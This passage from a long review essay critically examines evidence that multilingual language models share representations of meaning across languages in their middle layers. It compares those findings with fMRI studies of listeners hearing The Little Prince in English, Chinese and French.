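However, the mismatched sentences were chosen at random, and two random news sentences usually differ in topic, names and much of their vocabulary. A model whose middle layers represented only that a sentence was about an election, but not who won, would pass this test. The result shows that the representations of the two languages share some information about content, but it doesn't show how much they share.

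### Sentence structure, sums and code

A stricter test used COGS, a set of artificial English sentences paired with a logical notation for who did what to whom. For "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake", the notation gives Eleanor as the seller, Evelyn as the recipient and the cake as the thing sold. The sentence and its notation share many words, so their hidden states could be similar regardless of meaning. To control for this, Wu and colleagues took 2,233 sentences with two names and swapped the names in the notation, so that it had the same words but the wrong meaning (Evelyn sold Eleanor the cake). The sentences' hidden states were still closer to those of the correct notation than to those of the swapped one. This held when the researchers also shuffled the parts of the notation, so matching word positions can't explain the result.

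BLOOM did not do much better than chance on this test. It had passed the translation test, so passing the translation test does not guarantee that a model's shared space represents who did what. Wu and colleagues suggest that the difference may reflect how capable the models are, since BLOOM was arguably the weakest of the four.

The researchers also tested whether the hidden state just before a name was close to the word for the role the name was about to fill, such as "agent" or "recipient". They first replaced the names so that the models could not rely on having seen the sentences in training. In Llama-3, the word "agent" almost always had the highest probability, whatever the role. The correct role ranked first only after the researchers subtracted each role's average probability. Llama-2 did not show the pattern.

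For arithmetic, the paper compared the model's representations of expressions in digits and in English words. The representation of "5+3" was close to that of "five plus three", but this could simply mean that each digit is close to its own name. However, 13,293 pairs such as "5+3" and "two plus six", which have different numbers but the same value, were also closer than pairs with different values. For exact translations, the similarity above the baseline was high in the early and middle layers and then fell gradually to almost zero.

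The comparison rules out word-by-word matching, but the model may still represent only the rough size of the numbers. Expressions that equal 8 contain only small numbers, while results in the full set went up to 99, so a typical pair with different values also differed considerably in size. Comparing "5+3" only with expressions that equal 7 or 9 would show whether the model represents the exact value.

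Code rarely has an exact English translation, so Wu and colleagues used the logit lens on 974 short Python programs. At 6,923 commas inside lists, the word "and" scored higher in the middle layers of Llama-2 than the symbol that came next, as if the list were part of an English sentence. "Or" and "not" scored lower than "and", which rules out a general preference for short English words. In another 540 cases, the model was about to produce an input to a function. Its early and middle layers were closer to the English name of that input, such as "end", than to the expression in the program. These results show that hidden states for code lie near fitting English words, but they are weaker evidence than the other tests because they do not show that a program and an equivalent description produce similar states.

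### Pictures and sounds

A language model that accepts images cuts each one into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, which passes through the layers like a token. Wu and colleagues ran 1,000 photographs and their captions through two such models, LLaVA and Chameleon. They also ran 1,000 ten-second recordings, with labels such as "duck quacking", through SALMONN, a model for sound and text. In all three models, matching pairs had more similar representations than mismatched pairs. For sound, this effect appeared in the intermediate layers.

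Wu and colleagues stress that these models, unlike the earlier model CLIP, were not explicitly trained to represent images and their captions similarly. This is only partly true of LLaVA, because its image encoder comes from CLIP. Some of the similarity may have existed before LLaVA's language model was trained on images. Chameleon learned from text and images together, so it is the better test of whether the similarity arises without explicit training.

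Chameleon's results were also weaker. In LLaVA, the representations of photograph patches were much closer to those of the correct object labels than to those of random labels. In Chameleon, this was true in only one middle layer, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Even in LLaVA, results that clearly beat the baseline can be modest in absolute terms. When the researchers showed it plain red, green, blue or black images, the token closest to a patch was the correct colour word in slightly over 20% of cases at best. That is far above chance for a vocabulary of thousands of tokens, but it is low for images that contained nothing except the colour.

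Matching a photograph with its caption is also easier than matching concepts. If a photograph shows a man on a horse, the horse alone may bring it closer to its own caption than to one about a kitchen. A stricter test, which the photographs and captions don't provide, would apply the standard from Jackson and colleagues' simulations and check whether LLaVA's state for a picture of a pear is closer to the word "orange" than to the words "light bulb".

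### Changing the hidden states

Similar hidden states might be a by-product of training and have no effect on the output. To test this, Wu and colleagues used English words to change the hidden states for other kinds of input, then checked whether the output changed accordingly.

For sentiment, they passed "Good" and "Bad" through Llama-3, took the difference between the two hidden states at layer 17, and added it to the states for a Spanish or Chinese text at the same layer:

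h₁₇ ← h₁₇ + 5 × (h₁₇("Good") − h₁₇("Bad")).

Reversing the difference should make the text more negative. The researchers ran the intervention on 1,000 text openings in each language, then repeated it with "Good" and "Bad" in the language of the text. Separate models scored the continuations for sentiment, and also for fluency and relevance to the opening, to check that the intervention had not merely garbled the text. The table gives the average sentiment, where higher is more positive. Standard deviations over ten runs were 0.02 to 0.04.

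| Text | No change | More negative, text's own language | More negative, English | More positive, text's own language | More positive, English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 0.143 | 0.125 | 0.139 | 0.175 | 0.159 |
| Chinese | 0.178 | 0.152 | 0.161 | 0.153 | 0.179 |

Wu and colleagues call steering across languages "consistently successful", but these figures offer little support for that. English words raised the sentiment of Chinese texts by 0.001 and lowered that of Spanish texts by 0.004. Chinese words meant to make Chinese texts more positive made them more negative. English words worked about as well as words in the text's own language mainly because neither had much effect. The clearest success was in Llama-2, where English words lowered the sentiment score of Spanish texts from 0.144 to 0.097 and Spanish words left it almost unchanged.

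Taking the vectors from hidden states at layer 17 avoids a problem with the simpler method, which uses the rows for "Good" and "Bad" in the model's output table. The difference between those rows may resemble the difference between the rows for "Bueno" and "Malo", in which case the intervention could work without any shared space in the middle layers.

The arithmetic experiment had much larger effects. The researchers gave the model the start of a sum such as "4=1+3" and changed its hidden state at the plus sign so that it would produce 2 instead of 3. They built the change from English phrases that lead up to "two" and "three". They counted a success only if the model then added "+1" to make the sum correct, which happened in over 90% of 846 sums when the change was strong enough.

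The experiment shows that a change built from English words can select the corresponding digit. Wu and colleagues also take the extra "+1" as evidence that the intervention affected the model's reasoning. But once the model has produced the 2, its input reads "4=1+2", and any model that can add would continue with "+1". The "+1" therefore shows that the model could still add, but not that the intervention changed anything beyond the next digit. Wu and colleagues also intervened at late layers, 25 in Llama-3 and 30 in Llama-2, out of 32 in each model.

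In the code experiment, the researchers tried to turn the Python expression "range(end)" into "range(0, end)", which means the same but states the starting point. At layer 17 of Llama-2, they added the difference between the output-table rows for "start" and "end" to the state at the opening bracket. This worked in up to 67% of 159 cases. The desired output contains a zero and not the word "start", so the model did more than repeat the inserted word. They could not run the test on Llama-3 because it usually writes the longer form without the intervention.

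The researchers showed Chameleon images containing two colours and replaced the hidden states for one colour with a vector for a third, taken from English colour words. They then asked which two colours the image contained. An answer counted only if it named both the new colour and the unchanged one, which rules out the possibility that the intervention simply made the new colour's name more likely everywhere. The success rate exceeded 80% at the best layer, but the test covered only 48 combinations of four colours. Even without any intervention, Chameleon could not recognise other colours reliably or answer harder questions, such as which country's flag has these two colours.

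In the experiment on sounds, the researchers played SALMONN one of 1,000 animal sounds and shifted its states from the name of that animal towards the name of another. The model then had to answer whether the animal was a mammal, which needed a further step than repeating the inserted name. The researchers shifted mammals towards non-mammals and the reverse. The answers moved slightly in the intended direction both ways, which rules out a general push towards "yes" or "no". On average, "yes" remained more likely than "no" at every strength of the intervention, and it was already more likely for non-mammals before the intervention.

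The results for digits, code and colours show that English directions in the middle or later layers can control the output for other kinds of input, but not that the model normally does all its processing there. If a model had one route through a shared space and another specific to Chinese, a strong enough intervention on the shared route could still change the answer. None of these experiments tested whether understanding fails when the shared information is removed, which is the kind of evidence that semantic dementia provides in people.

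### Averaging a concept over several languages

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used activation patching, in which researchers run a model on two inputs, copy a hidden state from one run into the other and see how the output changes. In the first run, Llama 2 had to translate a word such as "book" from German into Italian, and in the second, a different word, such as "lemon", from French into Chinese. The researchers copied the state of the last token from the first run into the second, one layer at a time, for 200 pairs of inputs.

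After copying at layers 0 to 11, the model still produced the Chinese word for lemon. Copying at layers 12 to 16 made it produce the Italian word for lemon, and copying at later layers made it produce the Italian word for book. The output language was therefore determined several layers before the concept, and the researchers could change one without the other.

The order may depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work on recalling facts, in which the concept came before the language.

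These results are compatible with two explanations. Llama 2 may represent the concept in a form common to all languages and then put it into Chinese. Or it may represent a specifically French concept of a lemon and convert it with a procedure for French and Chinese alone. To decide between them, Dumas and colleagues took the states for one concept from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian inputs, averaged them, and inserted the average at the position of the French word. If each state is the sum of a concept part and a language part, then

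average state = concept part + average of the language parts,

and the concept survives. If the two are inseparable, the average should be a muddle.

The averaged states gave the correct Chinese word a higher probability than a state from one language did. Averaging over different inputs in the same pair of languages did not produce this gain, so it came from combining languages and not just from having more examples. The definitions Llama 2 wrote from the averaged states were also about as good as those it wrote when asked directly.

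This is better evidence for shared coordinates than a cosine. In the earlier example of languages A and B, which share only a geometry, the average of the two states for cat is (0.5, 0.5), which points in the same direction as language A's state for horse. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* found that separately trained models for single languages also share only a geometry. One would have to rotate their states before averaging them.

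Dumas and colleagues found that averaging helped in the same way in a larger Llama 2 and in Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen 1.5 and Aya 23, and they report that their findings also extend to Gemma 2. All of these models date from 2023 or 2024. The concepts were simple and mostly easy to picture, and the first experiment used only 41 words as sources. They note that they did not test concepts specific to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit" (the feeling of being alone in the woods). Testing such words would show whether the language part ever carries some of the meaning.

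### Shared features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The models discussed so far are small, and anyone can download their parameters. Anthropic has full access to its own Claude models, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024. A single unit in a language model usually contributes to many unrelated tasks, so the researchers trained a substitute for part of the model, with 30 million features that each respond to something more specific, such as the idea of smallness. They then traced which features influenced which others in producing an answer.

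Researchers gave Claude the same unfinished sentence in English, French and Chinese, asking for the opposite of "small". Features for smallness and for opposites activated features for largeness, and features that tracked the sentence's language determined whether the answer was "large", "grand" or the Chinese word. Of the 27 features the researchers grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were important enough in all three to remain after the researchers removed minor influences. Claude used similar mechanisms for each language, but the most important features differed between languages.

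The researchers then replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms from an English sentence, and Claude gave a synonym of "small" in the right language each time. Replacing the features for "small" with English features for "hot" produced the opposite of "hot", also in the right language. Replacing the early features that detect the language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. These interventions changed the task, the concept and the language separately, whereas the sentiment experiment could only show that a text had become slightly more positive or negative.

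The synonym features had to be set to about six times their normal strength, though the effect began at a similar strength in each language, about four times normal. An artificially strong signal can push a model into states it would not otherwise reach, so the experiment is better evidence of what the shared features can do than of how much the model relies on them.

To see how common such features are, Lindsey and colleagues used paragraphs on many topics and their French and Chinese translations. For each layer and each pair of languages, they computed

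overlap = features active in both texts / features active in at least one.

If 300 features are active for the English text, 300 for the Chinese and 100 for both, the overlap is 100/500, or 20%. Anthropic's researchers compared this with the overlap for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages, as Wu and colleagues did with cosines. Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts. Anthropic says in a summary of the work that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as large in Haiku as in the smaller model. Claude made the translations, which may be more literal than a professional's and so easier for it to match.

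Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the inputs they tried, and that their published examples are the successes. The method also does not explain attention, which moves information between tokens in a transformer. In the French example, the researchers could not trace the crucial step from "opposite" to "large" because it happened through attention.

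Another of their examples shows why steering can't prove that everything passes through one route. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude worked out Texas and then Austin, and replacing the features for Texas with those for California changed the answer to Sacramento. But the researchers also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that operated at the same time. Models could likewise process languages through more than one route, even if steering one of them succeeds.

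### Replications and exceptions

The pattern might have arisen because developers trained most of these models mainly on English. To find out, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained their own small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with the share of English between 20% and 90%. They extracted features as Lindsey and colleagues had done and gave each one a score for how evenly it was active across the languages:

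H = −Σ p log p / log 5,

where p is the share of the feature's active text passages that are in a given language. A feature that is active only in Arabic scores 0, one that is equally active in two languages scores 0.43, and one that is equally active in all five scores 1.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end, regardless of the share of English in the training data. A model trained without English showed the same curve, with its peak in layers 5 and 6. Meta's Llama-3.2-1B also showed this curve. In a four-layer model, the scores were about equal in all layers, so the three-stage pattern may require a minimum number of layers.

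A feature that responds to commas, or to the start of a sentence, would be active in all five languages and score close to 1 without representing any meaning. The test with translated paragraphs avoids this problem. Harrasse and colleagues partly address it by tracing the features involved in particular sentences, such as lists of the seasons. They again found multilingual groups of features in the middle layers.

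Newer and larger models show a similar rise and fall. *Soft Token Alignment for Cross-Lingual Reasoning* (2026) compared hidden states across 11 languages in ten models, including members of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The researchers measured similarity only at the first layer, the halfway point and the last layer. On all four sets of test questions, it was highest at the halfway point and dropped sharply at the last layer. Three measurements are too few to show where between the first and last layers similarity peaks.

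Not every result fits the hub-and-spoke model. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also broke hidden states down into features, and found that only 4 to 6% of those in Llama-3.2-3B were shared by the languages it compared, at every layer from 11 to 27. Training a version of the method to bring the languages' geometries closer together made them more alike in layers 14 to 22, but the resulting features were no more useful. The paper concludes that this model handles languages through largely separate pathways at those depths. In Qwen3-1.7B, by contrast, the shared proportion rose from 11% at layer 16 to 62% at layer 26, close to the end of the network, so neither model shows a peak in the middle.

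The low figure for Llama-3.2-3B is hard to reconcile with the curve that Harrasse and colleagues found in a smaller model from the same family, most likely because the two studies extracted and counted features differently. A method that learns separate features for "dog" and "chien" will find little sharing, even if the hidden states for the two words are close together. Percentages of shared features therefore depend on the method as well as the model, so one can't compare them directly across studies.

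The prevailing view is still that languages converge in a model's middle layers. In its review of earlier work, *Cross-Lingual Alignment for Decoder-Only Models using MoE Routers* (2026) describes shared spaces in those layers, with some language-specific structure at both ends. It adds that researchers have improved performance across languages by patching or steering hidden states to align them more closely, which is some evidence that the alignment is useful. But it also reports that stronger alignment can make a model lose information specific to a language or culture. If meanings converged without loss, aligning them more closely should not have this effect.

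All of these later studies are about languages. Wu and colleagues last revised their paper in March 2025, and all their interventions, along with their results on sums, code, pictures and sounds, used models from 2024 or earlier. The evidence is therefore newest for languages, an extension of the brain theory, and oldest for the senses, its original subject. Repeating the picture tests on a current model trained on images and text together, with pears and light bulbs instead of captions, would be more informative for the comparison than testing another pair of languages.

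## Brain-encoding studies of one story heard in different languages

Language models represent translations similarly in their middle layers. To see whether brains do something comparable, neuroscientists have scanned people listening to one story in different languages and checked whether a model fitted to one group's brain activity also predicts another group's. Each language had its own group of listeners, almost all of whom heard only their native language. The studies can therefore show that the brains of English and Chinese speakers respond alike to the same content, but showing that one brain responds alike to the same content in two languages requires listeners who know both.

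### Two ways to test a prediction across languages

In *Not Lost in Translation*, the forerunner of these studies, which used no language model, Honey, Thompson and colleagues (2012) scanned English and Russian speakers as they listened to a story. They measured how closely activity at each place in one group's brains followed activity at the same place in the other group's. According to Zada, Nastase and colleagues, who took up the idea in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, the two groups' activity matched only in the auditory cortex when both heard the story in Russian, which the English speakers did not understand. It matched in temporal, frontal and medial parietal regions when each group heard the story in its own language. The match in these regions must come from the content, because the story was the same but the sounds differed.

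Matching activity gives little hint of what that content is. The two groups might share the meaning of each sentence, or only their excitement at the same scenes. An encoding model narrows this down because it predicts only the part of the activity that relates to the text. Once researchers have fitted the weights for a voxel in an English listener's brain, they can test them on French listeners in two ways:

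1. They keep the English text, predict the English listener's activity for a new part of the story, and correlate this prediction with the activity of French listeners during the same sentences in French.
2. They keep the weights but replace the English hidden states with those for the French text, and correlate the new prediction with the French listeners' activity.

Only the second test requires the model to have shared coordinates for the two languages. The earlier example of languages A and B, which share a geometry but not coordinates, shows why. A voxel that becomes more active for animals and less active for means of transport has the weights (1, −1). In language A, its predicted activity is 1 for cat, −1 for car and 0 for horse. If a speaker of language B has a voxel that responds identically, the first test gives a correlation of 1. In the second test, the hidden states for language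 B give predictions of −1, −1 and −2, and their correlation with the actual activity is 0 because the model uses different coordinates for the two languages.

### *The Little Prince* in three languages

Most of the recent studies use brain recordings that Li and colleagues released in 2022. Native speakers of English, Mandarin Chinese and French listened to an audiobook of *The Little Prince* in nine sections of about ten minutes. Zada and colleagues analysed 49 English, 35 Chinese and 28 French listeners. (Their results section gives 29 for French, but only 28 fits their total of 112.) Each group was scanned on a different machine, in the United States, China or France. Differences between the scanners would make it harder to predict one group's brain activity from another's, so they can't explain why the predictions worked.

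The researchers took hidden states from three versions of BERT, a 2018 transformer that learns by filling in missing words, each trained on text in only one language. Because the three audiobooks differ in timing, they matched 1,649 sentences by hand and averaged the brain activity within each sentence. They fitted weights on eight sections of the story and used them to predict brain activity in the ninth. They also removed the effects of speaking rate, loudness and head movement from the brain activity. Then they applied the first of the two tests.

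Predictions from one language group worked for the others in the upper temporal lobe, the frontal and parietal lobes, and the medial parts of the default-mode network, which is active at rest and when people follow a story. A map of how well the predictions worked across languages correlated at 0.974 with the map for listeners of the same language. The two maps are comparable because in both cases the researchers compared one person's prediction with the average activity of other people.

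Accuracy was slightly lower across languages, and the difference was significant in the early auditory cortex and the superior temporal gyrus, where the brain processes speech sounds. This fits the hub-and-spoke model, in which regions that process the form of an input should have less in common across languages than regions that process its meaning. But sound features from Whisper, a speech-to-text model, also predicted activity in the early auditory cortex across languages, so this region was not entirely specific to each language. Some similarity between spokes is unsurprising, since English, French and Chinese shared 19 of the 63 speech sounds in the recordings. Successful prediction across languages is therefore not enough to show that a region represents meaning.

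For the second test, the researchers used multilingual BERT, a single model trained on 100 languages. Weights fitted with the text in one language predicted brain activity in listeners to another about as well as in the first test. The researchers also had OpenAI's GPT-4o translate the story from English into 55 more languages, and used the translations to predict the same listeners' brain activity. Languages that multilingual BERT represents more like English gave better predictions for English listeners. The correlation between similarity and accuracy was 0.87 for English listeners and 0.79 for French listeners.

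The model alone could produce this result, even if an English speaker's brain does not represent meaning in a way that is closer to German than to Arabic. If the model's hidden states for English are closer to those for German than to those for Arabic, weights fitted to English will work better with German than with Arabic. Translating the story from English may also have made the other versions more like English.

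### Predictions for 21 languages

Malik-Moraleda and colleagues (2022) scanned speakers of 45 languages from 12 families and found that all the languages engaged much the same network of frontal and temporal regions, mainly in the left hemisphere. De Varda, Malik-Moraleda and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Computational Models Reveal Shared Brain Responses to 21 Languages*, asked whether this network also represents similar content in each language. They used existing recordings for 12 languages and added recordings for nine more.

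The researchers applied the second test with 20 multilingual models. They fitted weights to all but one of the first 12 languages and predicted brain activity for the remaining language. The predictions were better than chance with every model, even when the languages belonged to different families. They were best with the models that represented translations most similarly, as expected for a test that depends on shared coordinates. Middle to fairly late layers predicted brain activity best.

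In a second experiment, the researchers fitted weights to the first 12 languages and to three older sets of English recordings, in which people had read or heard single sentences or whole stories. These weights predicted activity in the nine new languages. The method therefore doesn't require translations of one story, or that everyone listen rather than read. Neither word length and frequency nor similarities in grammar or sound between languages explained the results. De Varda and colleagues conclude that the languages mainly have meaning in common.

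The wide range of languages left little data for each one. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, note that each new language had only two or three listeners, who heard about four and a half minutes of speech. In his *Open review of de Varda and colleagues* (2025), Samuel Nastase, one of the researchers behind the *Little Prince* study, called the results compelling overall but questioned several steps of the analysis.

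His concern about location matters most for the hub-and-spoke model. The researchers averaged activity across all participants and all voxels and regions of the language network, which left one series of values per language. This average can't reveal whether the ATL contributed anything. They had also located each person's language network with a task in English. This may have selected voxels that respond to several languages, which would make the languages look more alike. Because the task requires fluent English, the participants had also all learned more than one language.

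Nastase also pointed out that the predictions within a language used the same people for fitting and testing, while those across languages used different people and more data. The gap between the two scores therefore can't show how much of the brain's response is specific to a language. The researchers also left out participants whose activity did not correlate positively with that of others who heard the same language. Nastase estimated that this removed around two thirds of the original languages or participants. His April 2025 review concerns the version of the paper available then.

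### A shared geometry that increases gradually

Encoding models always involve a language model, so a poor prediction may be caused by the language model. Guo, Hu and colleagues avoided this problem in *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry* (October 2026) by comparing the brain patterns directly. The paper covers 227 people from four sets of recordings, but its map of shared geometry comes from the 112 who listened to *The Little Prince*.

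From each section of the story they took 24 evenly spaced sentences and estimated the pattern of brain activity for each one. This gave 276 distances between pairs of sentences. They averaged the distances within each language group and correlated them between groups, separately for a small patch of cortex around every point on the brain's surface. The score for a patch is the average over the three pairs of languages:

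g = (r(Chinese, English) + r(Chinese, French) + r(English, French)) / 3.

A high g means that the three languages share a geometry in that patch.

The score was lowest in sensory and motor regions and rose gradually towards association cortex, which combines information from different sources. Across 400 regions, it had a correlation of 0.80 with the main functional gradient, a published map that orders the cortex from sensory and motor areas to the default-mode network. Noise could produce such a pattern, because a region with a clearer signal will show more agreement between any two groups. The relation remained after the researchers adjusted for how well two halves of the same language group agreed.

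The two maps differ in which regions rank highest. Earlier imaging studies link the regions at the top of the functional gradient to thinking about oneself and other people's minds, while the regions with the most shared geometry have stronger links to hearing, speech and language. This fits poorly with a theory that treats hearing as a spoke. One possible explanation is that long sentences usually have long translations, so differences in length could make the geometries similar in regions that process sound. Guo, Hu and colleagues corrected for word count and duration when they compared how brains distinguish concrete from abstract sentences, but they describe no such correction for the distances used to calculate g.

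They also trained a decoder, which does the reverse of an encoding model and reconstructs text from brain activity. When trained on listeners of one language, it worked better than chance for listeners of the other two. After training on Chinese listeners of *The Little Prince*, it could even help to identify which passage of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* French speakers were hearing in French. The decoder mapped brain activity to hidden states from only layer 20 of a small version of BLOOM, so the study does not show which layer would work best.

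Decoding across languages improved when the researchers used regions with a higher g. But the highest third comprised more than 130 of the 400 regions, an area much larger than a hub in the ATL. The graded version of the hub-and-spoke model allows a gradual transition from spokes to hub, but only within the ATL. A brain with several convergence zones, or with concepts distributed over many regions, could produce this map just as easily.

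### Whether the scans could detect the hub

None of these results count against a hub in the ventral ATL if the scanner picked up too little signal there. The *Little Prince* recordings have an advantage over ordinary fMRI here because the scanner measured the signal three times after each pulse, at 12.8, 27.5 and 43 milliseconds for English and Chinese listeners. If T2* in the ventral ATL were 10 milliseconds, the value invented earlier, 28% of the signal would remain at the first measurement, compared with 5% after the usual 30 milliseconds. But early measurements are less sensitive to blood oxygen, so the stronger signal may still reveal little about brain activity.

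It is uncertain whether the ATL was useful here. Zada and colleagues do not mention it among the regions where predictions worked across languages, and they describe Honey's results only in terms of broad areas. The map by Guo, Hu and colleagues covers the whole cortical surface, including the ventral ATL, but the temporal regions they highlight as contributing to decoding are in the upper and middle parts of the lobe. Data averaged over the whole language network, as in the study of 21 languages, can't show whether the ATL was useful.

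Yang, He and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed figures in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*. They used the same recordings to fit separate encoding models for English, Mandarin and French, mainly with multilingual BERT. The temporal pole was among the regions where predictions worked within a language. The regions they name as shared by all three languages include parts of the temporal, frontal and parietal lobes and the amygdala, but not the temporal pole.

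They also report averages for seven brain networks. The limbic network consists mostly of the temporal pole and the underside of the frontal lobe, where fMRI often loses signal. With the last layer of multilingual BERT, the average correlation between predicted and actual activity for English listeners was 0.006 in this network, and the 95% interval reached down to zero. The correlation was 0.026 in the default-mode network and 0.013 in the visual network, even though the participants were only listening. The limbic correlation was higher in other cases, with a maximum of 0.025 across layers and languages. The researchers checked signal quality by comparing deep brain structures with the cortex as a whole, but they did not report it separately for the ATL.

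A low score in the ATL could therefore mean either that the region does not represent what the text is about or that the scanner could not detect the representation, so these studies do not test the theory's main claim about location. They do show that much of the brain outside the ATL responds similarly to the same story in different languages. This is compatible with the hub-and-spoke model, since activity in other regions may depend on the hub, but it does not favor a hub over the alternatives.

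### Separately trained models also converge

The strongest reason for caution comes from the three single-language versions of BERT, whose hidden states Zada and colleagues had to rotate before comparing them. They put the states for 825 sentences into two tables, X for one language and Y for another, and looked for the rotation R that makes

|X R − Y|²

as small as possible. They then applied the rotation to the remaining sentences and calculated how well the two sets of states correlated.

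The correlation was 0.054 in the first layer, rose to 0.154 in the later middle layers and fell to 0.116 in the last. These figures are after subtracting the result for untrained models, which can reflect things like word order and word frequency. English and French were generally more similar to each other than either was to Chinese.

The correlations are low, but they may understate the similarity. A rotation in 768 dimensions has 294,528 independent parameters, and 825 sentences are too few to estimate them precisely. An imprecise rotation would lower the correlation for new sentences even if the two geometries were very similar. It is unlikely to produce a consistent correlation by chance, because the researchers tested it on sentences they hadn't used to estimate it.

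The English and French models are not connected, and neither learned from the other's language. Their geometries still became more similar, and the similarity peaked towards the middle layers, much as it does inside multilingual models. Similar geometry can therefore arise without a common hub. The same objection applies to the brain studies, because an English listener and a French listener are also separate systems that learned independently. Successful prediction from one listener to the other is closer to the alignment of two single-language models than to what Wu and colleagues found within a single model.

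Zada and colleagues argue that speakers of different languages develop similar concepts because they live in the same world, with similar families, needs and goals. They don't claim that the listeners have a common hub. On their account, three things are enough for similar concepts to develop: patterns of activity rich enough to represent language, a fairly simple way of learning from statistics, and a shared environment. Machine-learning researchers call a more general version of this idea the platonic representation hypothesis, after a 2024 paper by Huh and colleagues. It holds that different models become more alike as they improve because their data reflect the same reality.

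The results from BERT fit this explanation well. BERT was trained only on text, so whatever the three models share must come from what people write. But the sentences were careful translations of a children's story, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have reduced the differences between languages. Part of the similarity could come from broad topics, such as whether a scene is about a flower or a king. Texts written independently in each language would be a harder test.

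The researchers also speculate that the brain may follow a sequence similar to a language model's, quickly turning words into an abstract form and returning to a particular language only to speak. Their experiment could not test this, because fMRI is too slow to follow such a sequence and the participants only listened.

In one way, the brains have more in common than the separate models do. The models had to be rotated before they could be compared, but the researchers matched the brains by anatomy alone, and a prediction for a voxel in an English listener worked for the same voxel in French listeners. This shows similar responses in similar places, which may be because human brains develop and connect in much the same way. If each person has a hub for combining the senses, these hubs would also be in the same place and learn from the same world, but a brain without a hub could meet both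 conditions too.

### What the accuracy of a prediction can show

A language model might predict brain activity because it processes language as the brain does, or only because it distinguishes many of the same words. Yang and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with FastText, an older method that gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. FastText has no middle layers, so it has no place for a semantic hub, but it predicted brain activity at least as well as BERT in all three languages. In English, the average correlation across 416 brain regions was 0.020 for FastText, 0.016 for BERT's first word representations and 0.014 for its last layer.

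Context still made some difference. Adding BERT's last representation to an encoding model that already included its first improved the prediction in 46 regions. The test may also have put BERT at a disadvantage, because it received only one sentence at a time, about 15 words on average, whereas Zada and colleagues gave their models much longer passages. The story's simple language may have made context less useful too. Still, a model evidently doesn't need anything like a hub to predict brain activity as well as BERT did here.

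The correlations are very low. A correlation of 0.02 means that the prediction accounts for about 0.04% of the variation in activity. Much of that variation is noise or has nothing to do with the story, so even a perfect model of how people understand language would fall far short of a correlation of 1. The results also depend heavily on technical choices. Yang and colleagues used a standard curve in their main analysis to allow for the delay between a word and the change in blood oxygen. A more flexible method lowered the average correlation for BERT's last layer from 0.014 to 0.008, a larger difference than the one between BERT and FastText.

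Yang and colleagues did not find that a language model's early layers best predict sensory regions and its middle layers best predict a hub, as would be expected if the layers corresponded to stages in the brain. Most pairs of layers in multilingual BERT predicted most regions equally well, although the hidden states changed from layer to layer. GPT-2, an English model from 2019, gave a similar result, and the newer Mistral showed somewhat larger differences in a limited number of regions. Within one language, each region's best layer was fairly stable when the researchers resampled the participants, but its stability in one language was almost unrelated to its stability in another.

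This study's evidence that the middle layers do best is weak. Yang and colleagues describe the scores across layers as U-shaped, which would put the middle layers at the bottom, but then refer to those layers' superior performance. The paper is also inconsistent about context. Its discussion states that BERT's last layer did better than its first representations, but the supplementary figures show the opposite. Other researchers have found that successive layers match successive brain regions. Yang and colleagues don't dismiss these findings, and they point out that faster recording methods may reveal an order that fMRI blurs. Raugel, Rapin and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, comparing 17 language models with brain recordings of people listening to ten hours of an audiobook.

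The best layer can also depend on how a model splits up words. Guo, Wu and Yiu found that predictions for Chinese listeners peaked 1.8 layers later. XLM-R, one of the multilingual models they used, splits a Chinese word into 2.4 tokens on average, compared with 1.4 for an English word. They estimate that this difference explains at most about 60% of the delay. A model may need more layers to combine a word's tokens, so a later peak is weak evidence of where its representation of meaning begins.

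Their main finding is that accuracy depends on the languages a model was trained on. They compared LLaMA-2, trained mostly on English, with Baichuan2, which has the same design and size but was trained on more Chinese than English. The table shows average correlations in the language network as a proportion of the noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest correlation possible with these recordings.

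| Model | English listeners | Chinese listeners | French listeners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-2 (mostly English) | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan2 (mostly Chinese) | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| XLM-R (multilingual) | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The results in each column come from the same people in the same scanner, so differences between listeners or scanners can't explain why the order of LLaMA-2 and Baichuan2 reverses between English and Chinese. A low score for Chinese listeners may mean only that the model processes Chinese poorly, not that their brains represent the story differently. The paper also reports that scores are lower when the languages differ more in grammar, especially in a frontal region associated with syntax, but three languages are too few to establish this link.

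Guo, Wu and Yiu report a correlation, before correction for noise, of 0.172 for multilingual BERT and English listeners. This is about ten times the average that Yang and colleagues report for the same model and recordings, partly because Guo, Wu and Yiu considered only the language network, while Yang and colleagues averaged over the whole brain. One can compare models within a study that treats them alike, but correlations from different studies are not on a common scale.

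A high score also doesn't show which parts of a model produced it. In a multilingual model, the prediction could rely on components that all languages use, components specific to the listener's language, or both. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) tests these possibilities by disabling selected parts of the model and measuring how the predictions change.

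## Recordings from people who know two languages

A bilingual person holds two languages in one brain, much as a multilingual language model holds all its languages in one set of parameters. This makes bilinguals a closer parallel to the model than people who each heard *The Little Prince* in their own language. Researchers can also compare the same voxels, or even the same neurons, in both languages, so differences between people can't explain the results.

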